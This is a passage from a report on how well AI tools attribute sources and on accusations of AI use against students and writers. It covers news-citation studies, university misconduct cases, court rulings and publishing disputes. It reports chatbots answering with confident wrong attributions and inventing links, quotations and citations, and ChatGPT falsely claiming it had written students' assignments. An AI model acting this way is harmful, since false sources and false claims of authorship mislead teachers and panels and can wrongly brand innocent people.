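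ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they gave definite answers more often. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, which may explain why the tools couldn't find some articles, but a tool that can't find an article should say so rather than name a different one.

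Sometimes a tool cited a copy of an article instead of the original. For three of ten excerpts from the *Texas Tribune*, Perplexity Pro cited copies on other websites, although its maker had a partnership with the newspaper. The newspaper loses credit and readers as a result. A copy is nearly as useful to the teacher as the original because it contains the same words, but its date may mislead her. If another website republished the article a week after the pupil handed in her essay, the copy's date would seem to clear the pupil.

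*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covers a different task. Assistants answered questions about the news, and journalists checked the sources the assistants cited. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants. They judged that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems. The share was 72% for Google's Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The 31% includes answers that gave no source at all, so it is not a rate of false attribution.

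The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier round of tests by the BBC alone. Over the same period, the share of answers in the BBC's tests with a serious problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Because the assistants answered almost every question, a user could not treat an answer as a sign that the assistant had found good evidence.

These results are old for this field, and current tools are probably better. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. But they tested whether the chatbots got the facts right, which is a different skill from tracing an excerpt to its publisher.

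### Links that never existed

Search doesn't stop a model from inventing links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten systems, most of them with search. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. The archive doesn't hold every page, so some of the links they counted as invented may have been real.

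By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The highest rate came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. It gave 113 links per question, so a typical report had about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's equivalent invented 3.5% of its links, so the rate doesn't have to be this high in long reports.

None of the dead links given by four OpenAI models pointed to a page that had once existed, so the models apparently invented them all. A search engine with a slightly outdated index would return some pages that have since disappeared, so this suggests that the models composed some links themselves instead of copying them from search results. The companies don't publish enough about their systems for outsiders to confirm this.

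Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether a link works, and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged.

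A working link shows that a page exists, but not that it supports the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the EBU study, described many citations as "ceremonial" because they gave an impression of thorough research without supporting the claim. Perplexity once listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three. The others included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

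### Comparing two documents

Models do much better when the prompt includes the source. Berman and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that listed five quotations and their authors, including the quotation in question. When asked directly for the author, the models were nearly always right. But they only had to find identical wording and read the name beside it. In a plagiarism case, the wording may differ, and someone has to decide whether the resemblance is due to copying.

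The length of a match matters a great deal. Suppose a pupil and a journalist each write 800 words on the same subject without seeing each other's work. There are about 640,000 ways to pair a starting point in one text with a starting point in the other. If any two words match with probability *p*, independently of their neighbours, the expected number of chance matches of *n* words is roughly

$$640{,}000 \times p^{\,n}$$

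If *p* is 10%, a generous estimate, the two texts would share about six runs of five words by chance. A shared run of twelve words would occur about once in 1.5 million such pairs.

Words in real text are not independent of one another, so chance matches can be longer than this. Thousands of pupils have written that the mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell, and few of them copied it from one another. Names, set phrases and properly quoted sentences also produce harmless matches. A person who can see the matching text can usually recognise these at a glance.

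Text-matching software such as Turnitin's shows the passage beside the source it found, so the teacher, the pupil and an appeal panel can all look at the same words. A chat model's opinion that an essay "closely follows" an article gives them nothing comparable to examine.

Text matching misses sources outside its database and works poorly on reworded passages. The second problem matters more now that a chatbot can reword a page in seconds. PAN, which ran the contests in authorship verification, held tasks in 2025 and 2026 on plagiarism generated by language models. Detecting it requires recognising the same content in different words, which a language model should do better than software that looks for shared wording.

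Borrowed ideas are even harder to trace. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), experts examined research proposals that language models had written and found borrowed ideas that automated tools missed. A clean similarity report is therefore weak evidence that the ideas are original.

A sensible compromise is to let a model search for reworded passages but require it to quote both texts. An ordinary program can then check that each quotation appears in the text it is said to come from. *ResearchQA* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about scientific papers, includes an automatic check of this kind. The check is necessary because models also invent quotations. In the EBU study, Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included a statement attributed to a council spokesperson that the BBC could not find anywhere.

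### Five checks on a named source

Suppose a model tells the teacher that the third paragraph of the unsigned essay comes from a magazine article about coral reefs, and gives the article's title and author. She can find out whether this is true with five checks.

1. **Does the article exist?** She should search for the title on the magazine's website or in a library catalogue, and not rely on the model's link. In the Tow Center's test, Grok 3 sometimes identified the right article and then gave an invented link to it. A dead link is therefore no proof that the article is imaginary. But if she can't find the article anywhere, she has no case.
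2. **Is the passage in it?** She can search the article for an unusual phrase from the essay. If the wording differs, she has to put the paragraphs side by side and look for the same points in the same order, or for a shared mistake.
3. **Did the article come first?** She needs the date of original publication, because a copy may carry a later one. She also needs a reliable date for the essay.
4. **Could both have used an earlier source?** The pupil and the journalist may both have taken a sentence from the same press release or encyclopedia. Searching for the sentence elsewhere will often reveal this. The pupil may still have copied, but the model named the wrong source.
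5. **Does the essay credit the article?** Quotation marks and a footnote would normally clear the pupil. If she named the article but left out the quotation marks, she may have been careless instead of dishonest.

The fourth check is the easiest to forget. An exact match with an older article looks conclusive, and a busy teacher may stop there.

If the claim passes all five, the model's error rate no longer matters, because the evidence is now the two texts and their dates. A panel could reach the same conclusion without knowing that anyone had used a model. The panel would still not know which pupil wrote the essay, since a match with a magazine doesn't show who did the copying.

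A teacher cannot check a claim about style in the same way, because comparing the essay with a suspected pupil's other work is itself a judgement about style. How far she should believe the model therefore depends on its error rate with writers like her pupils, which nobody has measured.

A model that is usually wrong about sources can still be useful, because a teacher can look up the article it names. At ChatGPT's rate in the Tow Center's test, she would have to look up about three articles for every one that it had identified correctly. This would take her a few minutes and harm nobody, provided that she checked before she spoke to the pupil. But if a model named the wrong author, she might never find out, so even a model that is usually right about authors may not be safe to act on.

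### Where the checks fail

The advantage disappears when the model reports that it found no source, because the teacher would have to search everything the pupil could have read to confirm this. The EBU study shows that such answers can be unreliable. Perplexity reported that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had nothing on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it. In another answer, it noted that a Georgian broadcaster's website had no information about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

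The pupil may also have copied from a source that a model can't find by searching the web, such as an older sister's essay, a private message or a book that nobody has digitised. Even if the model guessed the source correctly, the teacher might not be able to get hold of it.

For borrowed ideas, even the right answer can be a matter of opinion. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to find the paper that a scientific passage cites, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the author's own citation. This standard is clear, but scientists often cite a convenient review instead of the paper that introduced the idea, and a model that found the earlier paper would be marked wrong. In an essay, the second check would also require judging whether two arguments are the same, and the fourth would require someone who knows the subject well enough to say whether the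 idea was already common. A claim about where an idea came from is then almost as hard to verify as one about style.

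## Accused students: records, surveys, appeals and court rulings

Universities have decided thousands of cases against students accused of using AI. The panel in such a case may have only a detector's score, a teacher's impression and the student's denial, whereas a panel judging whether a student copied from a named article can read both texts.

### How many accusations fail

Australian Catholic University (ACU) became the best-known example after the broadcaster ABC published *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The report cited internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and about half of the confirmed breaches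 involved AI, but she would not say how many students the university had wrongly accused.

These percentages conflict, whatever the total number of referrals was. If 90 of every 100 referrals concerned AI and ACU dismissed 25 of the 100, then at least 65 of the remaining 75 were AI cases, which is about 87%, not half. Some cases may have been unresolved, and some students referred over AI may have been found to have broken a different rule, but those explanations would have to account for many cases.

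Broadley said that Australian Catholic University (ACU) immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay the detector had scored as 84% AI, asked for further evidence and received the same essay without the highlighting. In its guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, ACU told lecturers to use the score with caution and to support each referral with appropriate evidence. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, after knowing about problems with it for more than a year.

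Even if ACU did dismiss a quarter of its referrals, the share of accused students who were innocent could be higher or lower. Suppose a university accuses 100 students, of whom 20 are innocent, and the panel clears 12 of the innocent students and 13 of the guilty ones. The record shows 25 dismissals, which is more than the number of innocent students. The worst errors don't appear in it, because the eight innocent students whom the panel punished count as confirmed cheats. If the panel demanded more evidence, it would dismiss more cases, and the university would seem to have accused more students wrongly even though innocent students were better protected.

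None of these figures gives a false positive rate for the detector either, because they leave out the honest essays that it passed.

British records mostly cover confirmed cases. The Guardian asked 155 universities for their figures under the Freedom of Information Act, and 131 replied. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) reports nearly 7,000 confirmed cases of AI cheating in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 a year earlier. Suspected cases rose up to fifteenfold at some universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024). More checking may explain part of the rise.

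Newton's list experiment suggested that between 9% and 35% of students had cheated with AI in a year. Even the low end, 90 students per 1,000, is nearly 18 times the confirmed rate. The two figures cover different years, but the gap is so wide that most cheating must have gone unpunished, even if every confirmed case was correct.

Few students take their cases outside the university. In England and Wales, they can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education, after exhausting their university's own appeals. The OIA received a record 4,234 complaints in 2025, according to its *Trends in complaints*. About 5% of them, or some 210, concerned academic discipline of any kind, and complaints about AI were not growing rapidly. The OIA suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light. The figures therefore miss any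 wrongly accused student who accepted a warning rather than spend months on an appeal.

### What an accusation does to a student

An accusation can do lasting damage even if the university withdraws it. Madeleine, a nursing student at ACU, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she waited, and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. Other students told the ABC that they had little time to respond and then waited months. ACU's integrity officers asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

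The main survey of accused students is small. In *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, Curtis and White (2026) asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a misconduct investigation. Twenty-two had, and they filled in a standard questionnaire about how they had felt at the time. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety, a level found in about 2% of the general population. Half reported severe depression symptoms, and only three were in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress.

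With only 22 people in the study, "half" could plausibly mean anything from about 30% to 70% of accused students. They were also recalling a bad time, and nobody had measured their anxiety beforehand. Student Voice AI's *Students recalled severe distress during misconduct proceedings* (2026) likewise describes the study as small and retrospective. The survey covered misconduct of every kind and did not separate innocent students from guilty ones, so we can't tell from it how a false accusation of using AI affects students. But the scores are so far above normal that accusations probably cause serious distress. One student, whose case took about six weeks, could no longer function alone and so moved back in with family.

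Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of UK students who used AI felt stressed about being wrongly flagged. Studiosity, which sells student support services, paid for the poll and has an interest in the result. Students discussing accusations on Reddit described pressure over high-stakes grades and a loss of trust in their teachers, according to a summary of a thematic analysis in the University of Warwick's *Accused*. Students who post about an accusation are probably angrier than those who don't.

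Curtis and White found that students who did not speak English as a first language were over-represented among the accused. This doesn't show that detectors caused the imbalance, because these students may use AI more for translation and polishing, misunderstand the rules more often or attract more suspicion from markers. They may also have more to lose, since an international student who is expelled can lose the right to stay in the country.

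### Asking ChatGPT at Texas A&M University–Commerce

The best-known accusation based on a chat model's answer came in May 2023. Jared Mumm, who taught an agriculture class at Texas A&M University–Commerce, told students he had run their assignments through ChatGPT and that, according to its output, it had written them. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) reports that he later reversed his position.

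Texas A&M University-Commerce stated that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation because of the issue. News reports that seniors had failed and been denied their diplomas were wrong. Some students received a temporary "X", meaning incomplete, while Mumm worked through the assignments with them individually, and he soon exonerated several.

ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other people, so its claim was worthless as evidence. Mumm could have discovered this in a few minutes by pasting in something he had written before ChatGPT existed. Today's best models are far better at recognising machine prose, but the same check would still help a teacher who doesn't know how accurate a particular chatbot is.

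### Orion Newby against Adelphi University

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history essay that his professor thought AI had written. Turnitin's detector reportedly gave the essay a score of 100%, but the violation report did not explain how the detector reached it, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Newsday reports that the university also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby said his only help came from a tutor in Adelphi's programme for autistic students. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and denied his appeal.

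He sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging official decisions that also applies to private universities. On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled that the finding and the denial of his appeal were "without valid basis and devoid of reason", and ordered Adelphi to clear his record, as Newsday reported.

The judge mainly faulted how Adelphi had handled the case. Newby had submitted results from other AI detectors that contradicted Turnitin's, and the university had not meaningfully addressed them, according to the law firm LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*. The professor had also suggested in an email that he expected the academic integrity office to evaluate the matter independently, which in the judge's view weakened the original accusation. If the office was relying on him, nobody had done the evaluation. Adelphi had also failed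 to follow its own Code of Conduct, which it wrongly argued did not apply to plagiarism cases.

Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education* notes that the ruling came when Adelphi asked the court to dismiss the suit. The judge did not need to decide whether Turnitin's detector works or whether the other detectors were better. A clean result from an accurate detector can be good evidence of innocence, because such a detector rarely misses machine-written text. It is much weaker evidence if the student tried six detectors and submitted the two best results, so a panel should ask which detectors the student used and what all the results were.

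Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the phrase "completely false" to the judge, but in Newsday's report it is Newby's description of the allegation. The difference matters because a court can find a decision unreasonable without finding the student innocent. Plagiarism Today also notes that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn universities' decisions on academic integrity, so Newby's victory is unusual.

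### Haishan Yang against the University of Minnesota

Courts have sided with the University of Minnesota in a case with a much heavier penalty. Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took a preliminary exam remotely from Morocco in August 2024 and could use class materials. Faculty members said his answers showed signs of AI, and the university expelled him. He denies using AI and calls the accusation a conspiracy. He lost his student visa because of the expulsion, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*.

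His professors also pointed to a homework assignment from a year earlier that contained the words "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". Yang said he had used AI only to check his English, and the university gave him a warning. The words look like an instruction to a chatbot that he forgot to delete, which would be much better evidence of AI use than a detector's score. But they were in the homework, so they make AI use in the exam more believable without showing that any occurred.

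Yang sued in federal and state courts. TechSpot reports that he sought $575,000 in the federal case and $760,000 for defamation. A federal judge dismissed his suit against the professors and the university on 31 October 2025. According to LCW's *Federal court upholds university's disciplinary process in AI misconduct case*, the court found that he had received due process because he had detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. It also held that some of his claims were premature because he had not used all the remedies available in Minnesota. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he could sue again.

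Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Yang's expulsion on 2 February 2026 because substantial evidence supported it. Less than a week earlier, the New York court had ruled for Newby. The University of Minnesota had held a hearing and had evidence from several faculty members, while Adelphi had left the student's evidence unanswered. The different rulings therefore don't show that Yang cheated and Newby didn't.

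### The Michigan suit and the Houston-Downtown appeal

A lawsuit against the University of Michigan has attracted attention as a test of whether detectors and markers discriminate against disabled students, but the court has not yet ruled on that question. The university put an undergraduate on disciplinary probation for allegedly using AI in course papers and had her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She has generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and argues that people could mistake her "disability-related writing traits" for AI writing. She sued on 9 February 2026 under disability law and for due process violations. She also says the university denied her accommodations during her appeal, according to Government Technology's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*.

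On 28 July 2026 Judge Laurie Michelson ruled only that the student could not sue as "Jane Doe". The student had argued that using her name would link her to alleged dishonesty and to her mental health, and could harm her career as a doctor. According to Reason, the judge found that these fears did not outweigh the presumption that court proceedings are open. A student in this position must therefore either accept the finding against her or sue under her own name, which permanently links her to the accusation even if she wins.

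Appeals within a university are much less public. Wallace (2026) reported in October, in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, that a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown had won an appeal against an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated assignments. According to a university form, the department chair decides first, and if the student or the teacher appeals, the dean can uphold, reject or modify that decision. Such reversals seldom become known unless the student talks to a reporter, so court rulings are a poor guide to how often universities reverse their decisions.

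### Five decisions by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator

The OIA has published short, anonymous summaries of its decisions under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. A numbered set of five from July 2025 covers different kinds of evidence.

| Student | Evidence against the student | OIA's main criticism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Detector report and comparison with other essays | The panel did not share some of the comparison evidence or properly consider the student's planning notes | Justified |
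| International student | Turnitin flag, then a poor oral examination | The university shared none of its evidence beforehand and did not ask how the student had worked | Justified |
| Student with a dissertation | Admission of undeclared AI use | None that changed the result | Not justified |
| International student | Turnitin flag and an alleged admission | The panel misreported what the student had said | Partly justified |
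| Postgraduate student | Turnitin flag and false references | The university did not explain why it rejected the student's drafts and sources | Settled |

"Justified" means that the OIA upheld the complaint, not that it found the student innocent. In most of these cases, the OIA recommended a new decision or the university offered one. The autistic student later reported that the university found no misconduct the second time. The same software had flagged an earlier essay by this student, and the university had accepted that the student did not use AI for it. Two wrongful flags for one writer are what we would expect if a detector makes more errors on certain writing styles.

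The case of the false references is the hardest to judge. The university treated them as a strong sign of AI use. The student said they were recording errors, supplied the correct sources and produced earlier versions of the essay. A wrong page number is a very different mistake from a reference to a book that does not exist. The OIA did not decide which explanation was right, but it was concerned that the university had given no reasons for rejecting the student's.

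In the partly justified case, the student, a non-native English speaker, had told the examiners about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to using AI to translate and paraphrase texts, although it had a full transcript that contained no such confession. The OIA also criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. That is the closest any of these decisions came to questioning the detector itself. The OIA left a separate finding of collusion in place because someone else had helped with the work more than the university's proofreading policy allowed.

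The OIA chose these cases for their lessons, so they can't show how often students win. It found 61% of all complaints about academic discipline in 2025 not justified.

### Standards of proof

Under the OIA's *Casework note*, a university must prove misconduct on the balance of probability, and the student does not have to disprove it. The university should share all its evidence, including detector reports, and weigh them against other information. It should also consider whether assumptions about AI use are biased against a student's writing style.

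"On the balance of probability" means more likely than not, so the university needs a probability of guilt above 50%, which is a low bar for a finding that can end a degree. In the earlier example with a base rate of 2%, a flagged essay had a 63% chance of being machine-written. If the school banned all such use, a panel could in theory find every flagged student guilty and meet the standard, although 37 in every 100 would be innocent. The duty to consider other evidence therefore protects students more than the standard of proof does.

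Courts that review a university's decision usually ask a different question from the panel's.

| Who decides | The question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A university panel in England or Wales | Is misconduct more likely than not? | The five OIA cases |
| The Minnesota Court of Appeals | Did substantial evidence support the decision? | Yang's expulsion |
| A New York court under Article 78 | Was the decision arbitrary and capricious? | Newby's essay |
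| An American federal court hearing a due process claim | Did the student get notice and a fair chance to respond? | Yang's federal suit |

Evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could accept it as enough to support the conclusion. Two panels could hear the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and a court could uphold both. A university can therefore win in court without having shown that the student cheated. None of these bodies has required a university to prove cheating beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, or to show that its detector would pass the tests that American courts apply to expert witnesses.

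Courts have good reasons to defer to universities, since judges don't want to mark essays and professors usually know their subject and students better. This deference is harder to defend when the decisive evidence is a score from commercial software that the professors can't explain either. A university could reduce the harm from mistakes by reserving severe penalties for cases with strong evidence beyond the score. The OIA already regards an educational response to minor or first offences as good practice.

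### The weight of an admission

Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly rely on what students say in declarations, vivas (oral examinations) and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

An admission can be excellent evidence. The student with the dissertation told the examiners about using AI to help write it, and had not declared this on the required form, so the OIA did not need to consider a detector's error rate. But a panel can easily treat an innocent answer as a confession, as happened to the student who looked up synonyms. Students can also confess falsely under pressure. In a suit against Yale University, a student in an executive business programme alleges that officials pressed him to confess after GPTZero flagged his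 final exam, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia*. Yale suspended him. Whether or not his allegations are true, even an innocent student has an incentive to confess wherever doing so can bring a lighter penalty.

Some hearings produce no useful evidence. A University of Melbourne student accused on the basis of Turnitin's detector told the student union (UMSU) that the panel asked only whether there was any reason the writing "might have come up as AI generated". Nobody can answer that without knowing how the detector works. According to the union's website, the student was then told that the technology was known to be unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation the following week. Melbourne has kept the detector but says it does not treat the result as definitive proof.

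### The case for screening

Universities also have a duty to students who follow the rules. In a blind study published in 2024, Scarfe and colleagues submitted essays written entirely by AI to five undergraduate take-home exams at a British university. The AI essays scored half a grade boundary higher on average than real students' work, and markers mostly failed to spot them, according to the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust*. If nobody checks, an honest student may get a lower mark than a classmate who did no work, and may lose a scholarship or a job to them. There is no case file for this harm because nobody tells the student it has happened.

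Most students may obey a ban on AI without much policing. In a survey of more than 6,000 UK students, 67% of those who used AI said they would not use it in an assessment if told not to, according to Times Higher Education. But people tend to overstate their honesty in surveys, and students who see others cheat without consequences may change their minds.

Another advantage of screening everyone is that a detector at least checks every essay in the same way, and a university can measure its errors. Without a detector, markers still have suspicions, and these can be unfair too. They may think an essay is "too advanced" for its author because of the author's accent, disability or earlier marks. ACU students continued to complain about accusations after the university dropped Turnitin's tool. One wrote on social media that they had been accused of using AI to create someone's heart rate.

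*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) argues that universities should stop using detectors as their main evidence until someone has independently validated them. Much of the evidence cited for this, including the 61% error rate on essays by non-native speakers, comes from older tools, and the best current ones do far better. But the recent independent tests did not include Turnitin's detector, so asking for validation is still reasonable. A detector that passed such validation would deserve more weight than Aformeziem's examples suggest.

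Many universities have already dropped Turnitin's AI detection. Aformeziem lists UCLA and UC San Diego (2024), the University of Waterloo (September 2025) and Curtin University (January 2026). Some British universities are leaving Turnitin altogether. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* that Newcastle will stop using its services after the 2026–27 academic year, and that Westminster and Southampton have also decided not to renew. These universities will also lose Turnitin's text matching unless they buy a replacement.

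### Drafts, oral examinations and supervised work

The easiest alternative is to ask students to keep their notes and drafts. A document's version history can show an essay growing over several weeks, which is strong evidence for a student who has it. But a student who writes in one sitting or on paper may have little to show, and a cheat can fake a version history by slowly typing out a chatbot's answer. Drafts are therefore more useful as a defence than as a test everyone must pass. Universities should also limit what they ask for. ACU's requests for search histories could have exposed health problems or anything else a student had looked up.

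Oral examinations are harder to fake, but they take a lot of staff time. Two examiners spending 15 minutes with each of 300 students would need 150 hours between them, not counting preparation. One examiner spending five minutes with each student would need 25 hours. Five minutes may be enough to find a student who can't explain their own argument, but a nervous student or one working in a second language may also do badly.

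An oral examination also tests understanding, which is not the same as authorship. A student may understand an essay that a machine wrote, or forget the details of one they wrote themselves. The international student in the second OIA case said that a long gap between handing in the work and the viva had affected their recall. The OIA found that the panel should have asked how the student had worked on the assignment as well as what they knew about the subject. If a university examines only students whom a detector has flagged, being called to a viva implies guilt. Examining a random sample of all students soon after the deadline would remove that implication, but it would cost more.

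Supervised exams are the most direct way to establish who wrote a text, because someone watches the student write, but they are becoming less secure. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports an expert's warning that a New Zealand case involving smart glasses was "the tip of the iceberg" and that banning the glasses would not solve the problem. Timed exams also can't test whether a student can research a subject for a month and revise an argument.

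The University of Sydney's "two-lane" system allows AI in some assessments, the open lane, and uses others, the secure lane, to verify what students have learned. Danny Liu, an educational technology professor who helped to develop it, told the ABC that the aim was to check "whether a student is learning, not whether they're cheating". The system removes many disputes about authorship because using AI in the open lane breaks no rule. The secure lane still requires rooms, staff and examiners.

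Charles Knight, commenting on Aformeziem's article, called take-home work "the massproduced hamburger of assessment" and argued that universities avoid replacing it because of the cost. Aformeziem agreed that the alternatives take more staff time per student. Detection software looks cheap partly because its price excludes the hours staff spend on hearings and the months students like Madeleine wait for a result.

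## Writers accused or misnamed: case reports

A student accused of using AI usually gets a hearing and can appeal, but the readers, prize organizers and publishers who act on an accusation against a novelist do not have to offer her either. She may learn of the accusation from social media. A model can also harm writers by naming someone as the author of a text they didn't write, or by correctly naming an author who had good reason to stay anonymous.

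### Scholars credited with invented work

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited a nonexistent book, which it attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the same university, noticed because he knew her work and the title was well outside her field. He found about twenty errors in all, including an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte published a corrected version, in which it disclosed its use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. Deloitte did not publicly attribute the false citation to the model, but language models often invent such references.

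Crawford suffered little harm because a colleague caught the mistake within weeks. Invented quotations are worse, since readers may take them for a scholar's real opinions. In May 2026, readers found that some material in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI, had been invented by a chatbot or appeared to be fabricated. According to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026), this material included quotations credited to Lisa Feldman Barrett, a Northeastern professor.

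A model can also misidentify the author of a real anonymous text, as Claude did when Kelsey Piper showed it her friends' messages. Those were private tests, so the mistakes did no damage. Naming the wrong person as the author of a threatening letter would be far more serious, as Steven Hatfill found after Donald Foster linked him to the anthrax letters.

### Correct names for anonymous writers

In July 2013 the *Sunday Times* revealed that J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by "Robert Galbraith". The newspaper had received a tip on Twitter and asked two academics to test it. One of them, Patrick Juola, compared the novel with books by Rowling and three other writers, and found that Rowling's were the closest match. He thought this was suggestive but not conclusive, and Rowling then confirmed that she had written the novel.

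Rowling had hidden her name because she wanted reviews that ignored her fame, which was a legitimate reason. The tip that revealed it came indirectly from a partner at her law firm, who had told a family friend. Rowling took legal action, and the firm apologised and made a donation to charity. She had a remedy because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, but someone who works out an author's name from the prose alone owes the author no such duty.

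In 2009 an English judge refused to stop *The Times* from naming Richard Horton, the detective behind a prize-winning police blog called NightJack. The judge held that blogging is a public activity, so Horton could not reasonably expect to keep his identity private. Horton deleted the blog and received a written warning from his force. In 2012 it emerged that the reporter had got into Horton's email, although the newspaper had told the court that the reporter worked out the name from public information. *The Times* paid Horton damages. A newspaper with a model that can recognise a blogger's prose could identify the writer without getting into anyone's email.

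Claude Fable 5.2 named more than half of the anonymous conference reviewers in the experiment, which exposed nobody because the researcher who ran it already had their names. But an author whose paper was rejected could try the same thing on a single review. Desai and colleagues think reviewers and other anonymous writers have few defences. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that have already learned from them, and having an AI rewrite a text only partly disguises its author.

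### Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for the following spring. In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor argued that the prose looked like a language model's, and a YouTube reviewer made the same case in a video nearly three hours long. Max Spero, the head of Pangram, ran the book through his company's detector and reported that 78% of it was AI-generated, according to Futurism's *Plot Twist*.

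Hachette cancelled the American edition of Ballard's horror novel in March, a day after the *New York Times* showed it evidence of AI use. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Hachette said it had conducted a thorough review. Hachette also discontinued the British edition. Ballard denied using AI and said that a hired editor had used it, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026).

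Her denial and Pangram's score could both be accurate, since a detector can't tell whether a writer or her editor put the text through a model. Finding out who produced the prose would require comparing the manuscript she sent to the editor with the one that came back.

### Jerry Falade's withdrawn deal

In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Texas, had an offer of more than $2 million from Minotaur, part of Macmillan, for his crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* and a second book. Thirteen other publishers had bid. His agents then withdrew the novel, telling publishers in an email that they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved" (Plagiarism Today, *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations*, 2026).

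An editor at another company had raised concerns while the book was on offer. The agency cut ties with Falade after a meeting on 29 July at which parts of his account changed, according to Arts Lounge NYC's *Artificial intelligence allegations a modern gatekeeping* (2026). His agent, Marc Gerald, said Falade had given conflicting answers about his use of AI. Falade wrote on social media that he was "Definitely innocent!!!" and told a trade magazine he feared that someone had put his book through faulty detection software. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that Gerald denied this.

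The agents concluded that they could no longer vouch for Falade, but they did not find that he had used AI. A changing story is a fair reason for concern, but outsiders can't judge how serious it was without knowing what he said. Publishers also have a financial reason for caution. The US Copyright Office holds that AI-generated material is protected only if a person contributed enough of the expression, and that writing prompts is not enough. A publisher that pays $2 million for an AI-generated novel may therefore be unable to stop others from copying it.

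### Thélyson Orélien and the Prix Goncourt

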